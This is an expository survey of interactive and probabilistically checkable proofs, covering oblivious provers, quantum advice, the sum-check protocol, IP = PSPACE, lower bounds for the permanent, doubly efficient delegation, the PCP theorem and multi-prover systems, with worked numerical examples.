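In **O₂P** (oblivious symmetric alternation), one prover argues for yes and another for no, and each sends a single string. For every input length *n*, the yes-prover has a string that makes the verifier accept every yes-input of that length, and the no-prover has one that makes it reject every no-input of that length, whatever the other prover sends. The verifier therefore reaches the right answer if the prover on the correct side is honest, even without knowing which side that is.

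A verifier can use two competing provers when it has a fast rule for ranking strings and the lowest-ranked string of each length is the right advice. Finding that string may take exponential time, so the verifier asks both provers for it and uses whichever string ranks lower. If either prover sends the true minimum, the verifier will use it, because no other string of that length ranks lower. The problems solvable this way form a class called OMIN, which lies inside O₂P.

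| Class | Honest hint for length *n* | Effect of a wrong hint | Known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| P/poly | A trusted string | Any answer, right or wrong | Contains P, BPP and some undecidable problems |
| YP | A string that settles every input | The right answer or "I don't know" | Contains P; inside NP, coNP and P/poly |
| ONP | A string that proves every yes | A yes-input may go unproved | Contains YP; inside NP and P/poly |
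| O₂P | One string for yes and one for no | No harm if the prover on the correct side is honest | Contains ONP and BPP; inside P/poly |

Each problem in O₂P has polynomial-size circuits, because a circuit can have both honest strings built in. Gajulapalli and colleagues proved that no single polynomial is enough for all of these problems by constructing, for each *k*, a specific problem in O₂P that has no circuits of size *n*^k.

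The usual proof of such a bound has two cases, depending on whether NP has polynomial-size circuits. If it does not, any class that contains NP also contains a problem without such circuits, which proves the bound. This step does not work for O₂P, which is contained in P/poly and so can contain NP only if NP has polynomial-size circuits.

Gajulapalli and colleagues used a counting argument instead. A circuit of size *s* can be described in about *s* log *s* bits. Its answers on the first *s* log *s* + 1 inputs form a list one bit longer than that, so there are twice as many possible lists as descriptions, and at least half the lists come from no circuit of size *s*. Any of those lists defines a problem that circuits of that size cannot solve. The difficulty is settling on one of them. Earlier work by Chen, Hirahara and Ren, and by Li, had shown how a verifier can do this with two rival provers.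 The search depends only on *n* and *s*, so the provers' strings can serve every input of length *n*.

The same paper proved that verifiers of this kind can decide strictly more problems when their time limit rises from *t* to *t*^(1+ε), for any ε > 0. The number of provers stays at two, so the gain comes from the verifier's extra time.

Hirsch and Volkovich have since extended the lower bound to a smaller class, reporting that for each *k*, OMIN too contains problems without circuits of size *n*^k. They also proved that if NP has polynomial-size circuits, then OMIN equals the polynomial hierarchy, a family of classes that starts with NP and coNP and allows longer alternations of "there is" and "for all". The hierarchy would then even equal a still smaller class, in which the tester accepts exactly one advice string for each length.

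### Quantum advice

Advice can also be a quantum state. An exact description of a state of *n* qubits may need 2^n numbers, so a few qubits might seem able to carry an exponential amount of advice. The class BQP/qpoly contains the problems that a quantum computer can decide in polynomial time, with error at most 1/3, when it is given a trusted advice state. This state has polynomially many qubits and depends only on the input length.

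Aaronson and Drucker proved that the quantum state need not be trusted if the verifier also receives a trusted classical string of polynomial length. In symbols, BQP/qpoly = YQP/poly, where **YQP** is the quantum counterpart of YP. They describe a sender, Alice, whose noisy quantum channel may damage the state on its way to Bob. A classical description of the state would be exponentially long, but Alice can send a different state along with a short classical string, which Bob can use to check that the state he received works in place of the original.

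*The Learnability of Quantum States* used an earlier version of this idea, putting random test inputs and their correct answers into the trusted string. A state that passes these tests gives the right answer on most inputs, but possibly not all. To get the right answer on every input, Aaronson and Drucker combined several states, each of which a few tests can identify.

A simplified example with inputs of length 20 shows why combining states helps. Suppose each possible state answers no on every input, or yes on exactly one. The verifier needs the state that always answers no. Testing for that state directly would take all 1,048,576 inputs, since a single yes could be on any of them. But one test, on a chosen input, identifies the state that answers yes only there. The verifier therefore asks for three such states, each with its yes on a different input, and takes a majority vote. At most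 one of the three answers yes on any input, so the vote is always no. In general, for inputs of length *n*, on the order of *n* functions are enough, and the number of tests for each is at most proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidate functions. Aaronson and Drucker's full proof also handles states that give no clear answer on some inputs.

Testing a quantum state can damage it. An early definition of YQP avoided this problem by testing one copy of the state and computing with another. But an unknown quantum state cannot in general be copied, and the standard methods for reducing error did not work under that definition. In the corrected version, the verifier tests the state and then computes with what is left. A good state must pass the test with probability at least 9/10. For any state with at least a 1/10 chance of passing, what is left after it passes must give the right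 answer with probability at least 9/10.

There is some evidence that the quantum part is needed. *Classical vs Quantum Advice and Proofs under Classically-Accessible Oracle* (2023) describes an oracle relative to which untrusted quantum advice makes it possible to decide a problem that can't be decided with trusted classical advice of polynomial length. Without an oracle, no one has proved that quantum advice is more powerful than classical advice.

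The theorem also helped to repair an older proof. In 2006 Aaronson argued that, for each *k*, some problem in PP has no quantum circuits of size *n*^k, even with quantum advice. PP contains the problems that can be decided by a coin-tossing algorithm that accepts yes-inputs with probability at least 1/2 and no-inputs with probability below 1/2, however small the difference. His proof involved writing the advice into a question to an oracle, which works for classical advice but not for a quantum state, because oracle questions are classical strings. Aaronson later pointed out the mistake, which left the claim for quantum advice unproved.

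Yirka (2025), in *Even Quantum Advice is Unlikely to Solve PP*, proved the full claim. He used the stricter class YQP\*, whose test does not use the input, and showed that an oracle for any problem in this class adds nothing to PP. The proof gives the verifier a completely random state. Such a state hardly ever passes the test, but PP can compare even very small probabilities. The proof compares the probability that the state passes and the verifier then accepts with the probability that the state passes at all. Because the test does not use the input, the second probability depends only on the input length, which makes the comparison possible within PP. Aaronson and Drucker's theorem then lets Yirka replace trusted quantum advice with an untrusted state and a classical string, and the string can be included in an oracle query.

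### What sharing costs the prover

A prover who sees the map can send a colouring for it, which takes 40 bits for 20 regions. A prover who knows only the number of regions must send one string that works for every three-colourable map of that size. Goldreich and Meir point out that this restriction applies only to the honest prover. A cheating prover may still tailor its string to the input, and soundness must hold anyway. Sharing one string among maps therefore doesn't weaken soundness, but it can make completeness impossible. Although each three-colourable map has its own short hint, a single short hint for all such maps of a given size exists only if NP has polynomial-size circuits.

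Even when a shared hint exists, it can be harder to find than a hint for a single input. With an NP oracle, a prover can colour a single map by asking at most 40 questions. A shared hint must be a string *w* that passes on every input where any other string passes. An NP oracle can check this for any one candidate, but there are exponentially many candidates, and the check alone does not identify the right one.

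In some cases an NP oracle is enough for the prover. Hirsch and Volkovich recount that Bshouty and colleagues showed in 1996 how to learn circuits with such an oracle and coin tosses. If 3-SAT has polynomial-size circuits, this method finds one in expected polynomial time. Hirsch studied problems in which all yes-inputs of a given length share one hint and the verifier accepts no other string on any input. The prover can then recover the hint bit by bit. For each position, it queries the oracle on whether any input of that length has an accepted string with a 1 there. None of these queries depends on the verifier's eventual input.

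Shared hints are also as powerful as individual ones when the verifier has enough time to read a list of hints. In NE, hints and running times may be as long as 2^O(n), so the prover can list a separate hint for each of the 2^n inputs of length n and stay within the limit. NE therefore equals its oblivious version.

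## Questions and answers with a single prover

In an interactive proof, the verifier questions the prover and can base each question on the answers so far. **IP** (interactive polynomial time) contains the problems that a coin-tossing, polynomial-time verifier can decide in this way with at most a 1/3 chance of error. The prover may be arbitrarily powerful, but the whole conversation must fit within the verifier's time limit.

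Conversation adds nothing if the verifier tosses no coins. Its first question depends only on the input, its second only on the input and the first answer, and so on. The prover can therefore work out the whole conversation in advance and send it as one written message. The verifier checks that each question is the one it would have asked and that it would have accepted at the end. If the claim is false, no sequence of answers makes the verifier accept, so no transcript passes the check. The transcript is thus an ordinary short proof, and the problem is in NP.

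With coins, the prover cannot write the answers in advance, because it does not know the questions.

### The sum-check protocol

Most of the power of interactive proofs comes from one protocol, which grew out of *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (1992) by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. The verifier needs the sum of a polynomial *g* over all 0/1 settings of its *n* variables. It can evaluate *g* at any one point, but it can't add up all 2^n values in the time it has.

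All arithmetic is modulo a prime *p*, and *g* has degree at most *d* in each variable. The prover claims that the sum is *H*.

1. The prover leaves the first variable open, adds up *g* over all 0/1 settings of the others, and sends the result. This is a polynomial *g*₁(X) of degree at most *d*.
2. The verifier checks that *g*₁(0) + *g*₁(1) = *H*. It then picks a random number *r*₁ from 0 to *p* − 1 and sends it to the prover.
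3. The prover must now show that *g*, with its first variable fixed at *r*₁, sums to *g*₁(*r*₁) over the remaining variables. The two parties repeat the first two steps for the second variable, with *g*₁(*r*₁) as the new target, and continue until no variable is left.
4. The verifier computes *g*(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ) itself and accepts if this equals the final target.

For example, let *g* = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ and *p* = 97. If x₂ = 0, every term is 0. If x₂ = 1, the four settings of x₁ and x₃ give 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the full sum is 4. The honest prover's first message is 2X + 1, and its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 3, which add up to 4.

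Suppose a cheating prover claims that the sum is 5. It cannot send 2X + 1, because the verifier would reject it when 1 + 3 is not 5. It has to send another line, such as 3X + 1. The table shows both provers when the verifier happens to pick 10, 50 and 3.

| Round | Honest message | Cheating message | Random number | Honest target | Cheating target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2X + 1 | 3X + 1 | 10 | 21 | 31 |
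| 2 | 21X | 31X | 50 | 80 | 95 |
| 3 | 50X + 15 | 65X + 15 | 3 | 68 | 16 |

At the end the verifier computes *g*(10, 50, 3) = 500 + 150 = 650, which is 68 modulo 97. The honest prover passes. The cheating prover has passed every check between rounds, but its final target is 16, so the verifier rejects.

A cheating prover can succeed only if a false target becomes a true one. While the target is false, the prover has to send a false polynomial, because the honest one adds up to the true sum. The false and honest polynomials are different lines, which meet in at most one point, so the verifier's random number hits that point with probability at most 1/97. Over three rounds, the prover escapes detection with probability at most 3/97, or about 3%. In general, the soundness error is at most *nd*/*p*, so a large enough prime makes it arbitrarily small. With *p* = 2^61 − 1, the bound for the same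 three rounds is about one in 10^18.

The prover must commit to each polynomial before it sees the next random number. If it knew in advance that *r*₁ would be 10, it could send 53X + 73. The values of this line at 0 and 1 add up to 5 modulo 97, and its value at 10 is 21, the true target. The prover could then answer honestly from then on and pass. A transcript of a sum-check therefore proves nothing to a reader who did not see the verifier choose its numbers. If the prover is honest, *g* and the earlier random numbers determine each of its messages.

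The verifier saves little with three variables, since it could add up the eight terms itself. With 100 variables, it checks 100 short messages and evaluates *g* once instead of adding up about 10^30 terms.

### From formulas to polynomials

To apply sum-check to a logical formula, one first turns the formula into a polynomial that has the same values when every variable is 0 or 1, a step called arithmetisation. "Not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*, and "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*. The clause "*x* or not *y* or *z*" is false only if *x* = 0, *y* = 1 and *z* = 0, so it becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)*y*(1 − *z*). Multiplying the polynomials of all the clauses gives a polynomial that equals 1 for each satisfying assignment and 0 for every other assignment.

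The sum over all 0/1 settings is then the number of satisfying assignments, and the prover can convince the verifier of that number. In particular, it can prove that the number is 0, which means the formula is unsatisfiable. Every unsatisfiable formula has a short written proof of this only if NP = coNP, but the prover can always convince the verifier in a short conversation. Since three-colouring translates into 3-SAT, the prover can also prove that a map has no three-colouring.

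For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, the prime must be larger than 2^100 so that the remainder determines the true count. The prover sends 100 polynomials with at most 401 coefficients each, and the soundness error is at most 40,000/2^100, which is less than one in 10^25.

The polynomial also has values at points such as *x* = 10, where the formula has no meaning, and the protocol depends on these values. Two formulas may differ on only one of 2^100 assignments, so a verifier that tested random assignments would almost never detect the difference. But their polynomials differ at nearly every point when the prime is large compared with their degree.

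Counting is not enough for problems in PSPACE. In the map-colouring game, the first player can force a win if there is a move such that for every reply there is a further move, and so on. This can be written as a formula that alternates "there is" and "for all", and every problem in PSPACE translates into such a formula. If *P* is the polynomial for the part after the quantifier, "for all *x*" becomes *P*(0)*P*(1), and "there is an *x*" becomes 1 − (1 − *P*(0))(1 − *P*(1)).

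A small example is the statement that for all *x* there is a *y* that differs from *x*. "*x* differs from *y*" becomes (*x* + *y* − *xy*)(1 − *xy*), which equals *x* when *y* = 0 and 1 − *x* when *y* = 1. "There is a *y*" combines these two values into 1 − *x* + *x*². This equals 1 at both *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, so the product for "for all *x*" is 1 and the statement is true. Reversing the quantifiers gives the statement that some *y* differs from every *x*. Under the same rules, "for all *x*" now gives *y*(1 − *y*), which is 0 at both values of *y*, so this statement is false.

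In this translation, each quantifier can double the degree of the variables outside it. In the example, *x* had degree 1 when *y* was fixed at 0 or 1, but degree 2 after the quantifier. After 60 quantifiers, a message could need more than 10^18 coefficients. Shamir overcame this problem in *IP = PSPACE* (1992), and Shen soon found a simpler remedy, which is to replace *P*(*x*) by (1 − *x*)*P*(0) + *xP*(1). This polynomial has degree at most 1 in *x* and agrees with *P* at 0 and 1, the only values of *x* that affect whether the statement is true. For example, 1 − *x* + *x*² becomes the constant 1.

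Each replacement takes one extra round. The verifier starts with a claim about the value of (1 − *x*)*P*(0) + *xP*(1) at some random *r*. The prover sends *P*(X), and the verifier checks that (1 − *r*)*P*(0) + *rP*(1) equals the claimed value. The verifier then picks a new random number, and the claim becomes one about the value of *P* at that number. If the formula has 60 variables, the conversation takes 60 rounds for the quantifiers and 1,830 for the replacements. All but the last 60 of the prover's polynomials have degree at most 2.

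So IP contains PSPACE. Conversely, a computer can search the tree of possible conversations, as Goldreich and Håstad did for short exchanges, while storing only one conversation at a time. PSPACE therefore contains IP, and the two classes are equal. The search also shows that an honest prover needs only polynomial memory, although it may need exponential time.

For the colouring game, the verifier asks the prover for the values of polynomials at points that correspond to no position in the game. It never sees a winning strategy or plays a move. The verifier needs the full formula to ask these questions, so the protocol can fail when the computation queries an oracle.

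### The permanent

The permanent is a good test of how much a prover helps, because we can now compare the resources needed to check it with a proved lower bound on those needed to compute it. The permanent of an *n* by *n* matrix is the sum of all products of *n* entries, with one entry from each row and no two from the same column. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has permanent 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The determinant uses the same products but gives half of them a minus sign, so here it is 4 − 6 = −2.

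That difference in sign affects how hard the two are to compute. Gaussian elimination computes the determinant in polynomial time. But Valiant showed that computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP, even for matrices of 0s and 1s, as Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The fastest method Aaronson reports for the permanent takes about 2^n steps.

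Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan gave a protocol that verifies the permanent in polynomial time. It shrinks the matrix by one row and one column at a time:

1. The permanent is a sum with one term for each entry in the first row. Each term is the entry times the permanent of the smaller matrix that remains after deleting its row and column. The prover sends the permanents of these smaller matrices, and the verifier checks that they add up to the claimed total.
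2. The verifier merges the claims two at a time. For two matrices *B* and *C*, the matrix *D*(X) = (1 − X)*B* + X*C* equals *B* at X = 0 and *C* at X = 1. Its permanent is a polynomial in X whose degree is at most the number of rows.
3. The prover sends this polynomial. The verifier checks its values at 0 and 1 against the two claims, picks a random *r*, and keeps only the claim about the permanent of *D*(*r*).
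4. Once a single matrix remains, the parties start again with its first row. They stop at a matrix with one entry, which the verifier can read.

For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2, 0), (3, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 2) has permanent 16. The 0 in the first row makes one of the smaller matrices irrelevant. The other two are the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), which has permanent 2, and the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), which has permanent 7. The verifier confirms that 1 × 2 + 2 × 7 = 16. The merged matrix has rows (1 + 2X, 1) and (X, 2), so the prover sends its permanent, 5X + 2, which is 2 at X = 0 and 7 at X = 1. If the verifier picks *r* = 10, it is left with the matrix with rows (21, 1) and (10, 2), whose permanent should be 52. To pass the verifier's checks, a prover that claimed 17 would have to lie about at least one of the smaller matrices and then send a false polynomial, which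 would agree with the true one for at most two values of X.

For a 100 by 100 matrix of 0s and 1s, the prover sends 338,349 numbers of about 525 bits each. Without the prover, computing the permanent by the best method would take about 2^100, or 10^30, steps.

No lower bound came close to that figure, and until November 2026 theorists could not even rule out that a polynomial number of arithmetic operations would suffice. The relevant model is the algebraic circuit, which starts from variables and constants, adds and multiplies, and may reuse intermediate results. **VP** contains the families of polynomials with polynomially many variables, polynomial degree and polynomial-size circuits. **VNP** contains the families obtained by summing a polynomial in VP over all 0/1 settings of some of its variables. Sum-check verifies sums of this form, so a verifier with enough numbers to draw from can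 use polynomially many arithmetic operations to check the value of any polynomial in VNP. The survey *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory* (2024) credits Valiant with both classes and with the proof that the permanent is among the hardest polynomials in VNP. That proof covers every field except those of characteristic 2, in which 1 + 1 = 0.

Earlier lower bounds for the permanent were weak or covered only restricted circuits. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (October 2026) includes the result that polynomial-size circuits of constant depth cannot compute it. For circuits of any depth, OpenAI had earlier proved a lower bound on the order of *n*² log log *n* gates. On 23 November, Anthropic proved that the permanent needs circuits of size 2^Ω((log *n*)^(4/3)), where Ω means "at least a constant times". Later that day, OpenAI proved a similar bound with exponent 5/4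 instead of 4/3. According to Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, OpenAI raised the bound a day later to exp(Ω((log *n*)²/(log log *n*)²)).

Each of these bounds eventually exceeds every polynomial, though slowly, so the permanent is not in VP. If the hidden constant in Anthropic's bound were 1 and the logarithm were base 2, the bound would reach *n*³ only at *n* = 2^27, about 134 million. The gap between this bound and 2^n remains open.

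The bounds for the permanent exclude fields of characteristic 2 because −1 equals 1 in those fields, which makes the permanent equal to the determinant, and small circuits can compute the determinant. VP and VNP still differ over these fields, as Zhou confirms with a polynomial built from complete networks.

According to Aaronson, both proofs of 23 November compress a computation and then finish with diagonalisation, an old method of constructing an object that differs from every item on a list. Fortnow adds on Computational Complexity that Anthropic's argument splits into two cases, only one of which needs diagonalisation. The proofs also settle a question of Valiant's about the determinant. The permanent of an *n* by *n* matrix can be written as the determinant of a larger matrix of variables and constants, but the larger matrix's size must exceed every polynomial in *n*.

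If we count the verifier's arithmetic operations, the prover therefore provably reduces the work by more than any polynomial factor, compared with a factor of about *n*^(1/4) for Freivalds' check. An ordinary computer might still compute permanents in polynomial time. On the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow gives an example of how much weaker algebraic circuits may be. Deciding whether a two-layer circuit of AND and OR gates can output true is as hard as any problem in NP. The algebraic counterpart is deciding whether a circuit computes a nonzero polynomial, a form of polynomial identity testing that a randomized algorithm can do quickly.

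### Provers that run in polynomial time

An honest prover in these protocols must do a great deal of computation. To write its first message in a sum-check with 100 variables, it may have to add up 2^100 values. To prove the value of the permanent of a 100 by 100 matrix, it must compute permanents of 99 by 99 matrices. The theorems guarantee that an honest prover can convince the verifier, but nobody could build such a prover unless far faster algorithms exist.

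Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum changed this in *Delegating Computation: Interactive Proofs for Muggles* (2008). Their protocol lets a verifier check the result of a computation that a polynomial-time prover can carry out, with much less work than repeating it. Protocols of this kind are called doubly efficient. Freivalds' check is an example for one task, but the new protocol covers any computation that can be expressed as a regular circuit with few layers.

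Each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. The prover evaluates the whole circuit and claims a certain output. The protocol then works down from the output to the input:

1. For each layer, number the gates in binary and treat the digits as variables. There is a single polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable that gives the value of every gate when the variables spell out its number. A layer with a million gates needs only 20 variables.
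2. The value of a layer's polynomial at any point is a sum over all pairs of gates in the layer below. Each pair contributes the sum or product of its values, multiplied by a factor that encodes the wiring.
3. The prover and the verifier run sum-check on this sum. At the end, the verifier needs two values of the polynomial for the layer below. The prover supplies them, and the verifier merges the two claims into one by drawing a line through both points, much as it merged two matrices for the permanent.
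4. After the last layer, the verifier has one claim about the polynomial for the input. It knows the input, so it computes this value itself.

The verifier never looks at the values inside the circuit. If the prover claims a false output, it must also make a false claim about the next layer, and so on down to the input, unless one of the verifier's random numbers happens to let it switch to a true claim.

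Suppose the circuit has *S* gates in *d* layers and the input has length *n*. The honest prover's time is polynomial in *S*. The verifier's time is *n* + *d*, multiplied by a power of log *S*. They exchange on the order of *d* bits, multiplied by a power of log *S*. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler (2012) reduced the prover's time to the order of *S* log *S*. Xie and colleagues (2019) reduced it to the order of *S*, so proving the result takes only a constant factor longer than computing it.

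For an input of 2^20 numbers (about a million) and a circuit of 100 layers with 2^30 gates each, the prover evaluates about 107 billion gates. Each layer needs at most 60 rounds of sum-check with three numbers per round, plus 31 numbers to merge the two claims. The whole conversation therefore takes at most 21,100 numbers, or about 160 kilobytes if the prime is 2^61 − 1. The verifier spends most of its time on the input, which takes about a million multiplications. If the wiring is regular enough for the verifier to evaluate the wiring's factor quickly, the verifier needs only a few million operations in total. The soundness error is less than one in 10^14.

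The number of layers limits how much work the verifier saves. If every step depends on the one before, the circuit has about as many layers as the computation has steps, and the verifier gains nothing over doing the computation itself. Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum (2016) removed this restriction for polynomial-time computations that use little memory. Their verifier takes little more time than it needs to read the input, and the number of rounds stays constant.

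The verifier also needs a complete description of the computation, including what every gate does and how the wires connect them, because it evaluates the wiring factor itself. A sorting program or a weather simulation meets this condition, but a program that asks a person whether a summary is fair does not.

A doubly efficient protocol can reduce the verifier's work, but it cannot let the verifier decide problems that a randomized polynomial-time computer could not, because such a computer could play both parts. On an ordinary computer, it is hard to prove that checking takes strictly less work than computing, since that requires a lower bound for a problem that is already easy. Zhou describes a November 2026 result by Weis about a problem with polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits. Any circuit for this problem whose gates have at most two inputs needs on the order of *n*(log *n*)^η gates,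 for some constant η > 0. The verifier of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum takes time *n* multiplied by a power of log *n*, so this lower bound is too small to show that checking takes less work than computing.

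## Long proofs read in a few places, and provers kept apart

In a sum-check, the verifier reads every message the prover sends. It can read far less if the prover writes out a whole proof before the verifier tosses any coins. The verifier then reads the proof at only a few random places. Theorists call this a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP.

The lazy map verifier already works this way by checking one random border, but it can easily miss an error. A colouring of a 200-region map may have a single clash among its 594 borders. The verifier then needs 412 random checks to bring its chance of missing the clash below one half, and larger maps need proportionally more. By the PCP theorem, the same claim can be proved in another format where the number of checks does not grow with the map.

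### The PCP theorem

Arora and Safra, together with Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy, proved the theorem in 1992. A problem is in NP exactly when some polynomial-time verifier meets these conditions on every input of length *n*:

- It tosses O(log *n*) coins and reads a constant number of bits of the proof.
- If the answer is yes, some proof makes it accept with probability 1.
- If the answer is no, every proof makes it accept with probability at most 1/2.

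In symbols, NP = PCP(O(log *n*), O(1)). Twenty repetitions bring the error below one in a million, and the number of bits read is still constant. The limit on coins also limits the proof's length. With *c* log₂ *n* coins there are *n*^c outcomes, so a verifier that reads *q* bits per run can read at most *qn*^c positions across all outcomes.

In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding the original proof and calls Dinur's later proof the most famous example of a better version. Dinur starts with a network of constraints, such as map borders whose two sides must have different colors. If the claim is false, every assignment violates at least one constraint, but perhaps only one. Each round of her construction rebuilds the network so that the violated fraction at least doubles, until it reaches a fixed constant. Each round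 enlarges the network by a constant factor, and there are only logarithmically many rounds, so the final size is polynomial.

The theorem mainly reduces how much of the proof the verifier reads. The verifier still has to read the map and work out which bits of the proof to look up. The prover has to write a proof that is longer than the colouring. A prover who has a colouring can do this in polynomial time, but the theorem does not help anyone find a colouring. The extra length can be modest. *Improved Multilayered PCPs and Hypergraph Vertex Cover* (2026) builds on a construction that turns a formula of size *n* into constraints of total size *n* log^C *n*, for a constant *C*. The prover must also fix the proof before it learns which bits the verifier will read.

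### Testing whether a table is linear

One component of the original proof is the Hadamard encoding, which turns a string *u* of *k* bits into a table of 2^k bits, with one entry for each *k*-bit string *x*. The entry at *x* is 1 if *u* has an odd number of 1s in the positions where *x* has a 1, and 0 otherwise. For *u* = 101, the entries from *x* = 000 to *x* = 111 are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. Changing even one bit of *u* changes exactly half the table, so random checks can find small differences between strings.

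Tables of this kind are linear, meaning that the entry at *x* plus the entry at *y* equals the entry at *x* + *y*, with all additions modulo 2. Every linear table encodes some *u*. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's linearity test picks *x* and *y* at random, reads the entries at *x*, *y* and *x* + *y*, and accepts if the first two sum to the third.

Suppose a table has bad entries in 10% of its positions, meaning entries that differ from those of the nearest linear table. The linear table passes the test for every choice of *x* and *y*, so the original table fails exactly when an odd number of the three entries the test reads are bad.

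1. Each of the three positions is uniformly random, so the three chances of hitting a bad one add up to 0.3.
2. Any two of the positions are independent, so each of the three pairs is bad with probability 0.01. The sum in step 1 counts a bad pair twice, although two errors cancel and the test passes. Subtracting 2 × 3 × 0.01 leaves 0.24.
3. Step 2 subtracts too much when all three positions are bad. Correcting this adds four times the probability of that event, which is at most 0.01.

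The test therefore catches the table with probability between 24% and 28%. Repeating it 17 times reads 51 bits and catches the table more than 99% of the time, whether the table has a thousand entries or 2^100.

A table with 1% bad positions will often pass, but the verifier can still use it. To learn the correct entry at *x*, the verifier picks a random *r* and adds the entries at *r* and *x* + *r*. Each of these positions is uniformly random, so the result is wrong with probability at most 2%, even if the prover corrupted the entry at *x* on purpose.

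These tools already give a proof that the verifier reads in a constant number of places. Three-colouring translates into a system of quadratic equations modulo 2. The prover writes one table for the solution *u* and another for all products of two bits of *u*. The verifier tests both tables for linearity and checks at random places that the second contains products from the first. It then adds up a random selection of equations and uses the second table to check their sum. If *u* violates any equation, this sum is wrong half the time.

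The drawback is the proof's length. With 20 unknowns there are 400 products, so the second table has 2^400 entries, more than 10^120. The original proof of the PCP theorem encodes the long parts with polynomials, which need far less space, and applies the Hadamard encoding only to very small pieces.

### A prover who sees the questions first

All of this fails if the prover may choose its answers after seeing the positions. In the linearity test, the prover can make up bits for *x* and *y* and give their sum for *x* + *y*. It then passes every time, although its answers need not come from any one table.

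Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg all border one another, so any written three-colouring gives two neighbours the same colour on at least one of the six borders. A verifier that checks one border at random catches this with probability at least 1/6. If the verifier instead asks a prover for the colours on both sides of a border, and the prover can choose them after seeing the question, it can name two different colours and always pass.

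A second prover fixes this. The verifier picks a random border and asks Alice for the colours of the two regions it separates. It then picks one of those regions at random and asks Bob for its colour. It accepts if Alice's two colours differ and Bob's answer matches hers for that region. Alice and Bob may agree on a plan beforehand, but they cannot communicate once the questions start.

Bob sees only the name of a region, so his plan amounts to a complete colouring, fixed before the verifier picked the border. That colouring has a clash on at least one border, which the verifier picks with probability at least 1/6. On that border, Alice must disagree with Bob about at least one region, and the verifier asks Bob about that region at least half the time. The verifier therefore catches the lie with probability at least 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12.

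| Source of the answers | Best chance of passing one check | After 50 checks |
|---|---|---|
| A written colouring | 5/6 | About 1 in 9,100 |
| One prover who sees both regions | 1 | 1 |
| Two provers who cannot communicate | 11/12 | About 1.3% |

The method also works for longer proofs. The verifier asks Alice all its questions and asks Bob one of them, chosen at random. Cryptographic commitments can also keep a live prover from changing its answers to suit earlier questions, as can restoring an AI model to the same saved state before each question.

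The figure for two provers assumes that the verifier asks its 50 questions one at a time. If Alice and Bob each receive all their questions at once, their answer to one question can depend on the others, and the chances may not multiply. Raz proved in the 1990s that the error still falls exponentially. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a similar theorem for provers who share quantum particles.

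### Two provers and exponentially long proofs

**MIP** (multi-prover interactive proofs) is the class of problems that a polynomial-time verifier can decide by questioning provers who cannot communicate with each other. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1990 that MIP = NEXP, and two provers are enough. These provers cooperate, unlike debaters, who argue for opposite answers.

A short program computes the borders of the map with 2^60 regions, and Alice uses sum-check to prove that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. To finish sum-check, the verifier needs the value of a polynomial that depends on the colouring, which is too long to read. Alice therefore supplies the missing values of a polynomial that encodes the colouring, and the verifier checks one of them by asking Bob for it. The verifier also tests whether Bob's answers fit a low-degree polynomial, much as the linearity test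 checks whether a table is linear.

Two provers cannot go beyond NEXP. Their complete tables of answers would form an exponentially long written proof, and a computer with exponential time could check it by trying all the verifier's coin tosses.

Entanglement removes that limit. Ji, Natarajan, Vidick, Wright and Yuen proved in 2020 that MIP\* = RE. In MIP\*, the provers may share entangled quantum particles, which can correlate their answers but don't let them communicate. RE contains every problem whose yes answers a computer would eventually confirm. Such provers could convince a polynomial-time verifier that a program halts, however long it runs, but not that a program runs forever. Mousavi and Spirig note in *A Quantum Unique Games Conjecture* that the quantum versions of some familiar constraint problems are undecidable for this reason. With a single prover, quantum messages don't extend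 the verifier's reach beyond PSPACE. Aaronson reports that Liu proved in November 2026 that two such messages are enough to cover all of PSPACE.

### What follows without a conjecture

An algorithm that runs for about 2^n steps can simulate each polynomial-time algorithm on an input reserved for that algorithm and output the opposite answer. It therefore decides a problem that no polynomial-time algorithm can decide. That problem is in NEXP, so a verifier with two provers can decide it in polynomial time. This proves that such a verifier can decide more problems than a polynomial-time computer that tosses no coins.

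But the verifier tosses coins, so a fair comparison gives the lone computer coins too, and nobody has proved that BPP differs from NEXP. An algorithm that runs for *n*^k steps may toss *n*^k coins, so simulating all its possible runs takes about 2^(n^k) steps. For any fixed *k* this is still exponential time, and we can use the simulation to construct a problem that no coin-tossing algorithm solves in *n*^k steps. The verifier also needs more than *n*^k steps for that problem, so this does not prove a strict gain. If P = BPP, the gain holds with coins as well.

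The nearest results of autumn 2026 do not settle whether BPP differs from NEXP. OpenAI proved in October that L = BPL, meaning that a computer with memory logarithmic in the input length can solve no more problems with random coin flips than without them. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) calls this one of the great conjectures short of P = BPP. The proof of VP ≠ VNP applies only to algebraic circuits, so it does not separate BPP from NEXP either.

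No one has proved that two provers can do more than one, since PSPACE and NEXP might be equal. Fortnow asked in his 1989 thesis whether an oracle separates IP from MIP. In 2026 Bouland, Huang, Natarajan, Shalit and Tal found one, using earlier work by Aaronson and others. Their result does not carry over to computation without oracles, because the proof of MIP = NEXP does not relativise.

### Unique games

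In the colouring game with Alice and Bob, Alice's answer allows Bob only one reply, but several of her answers are compatible with his "red". A game is *unique* if every answer by either prover is compatible with exactly one answer by the other. In two-colouring, for example, the verifier asks Alice about one region and Bob about its neighbour, and if Alice answers red, Bob must answer blue.

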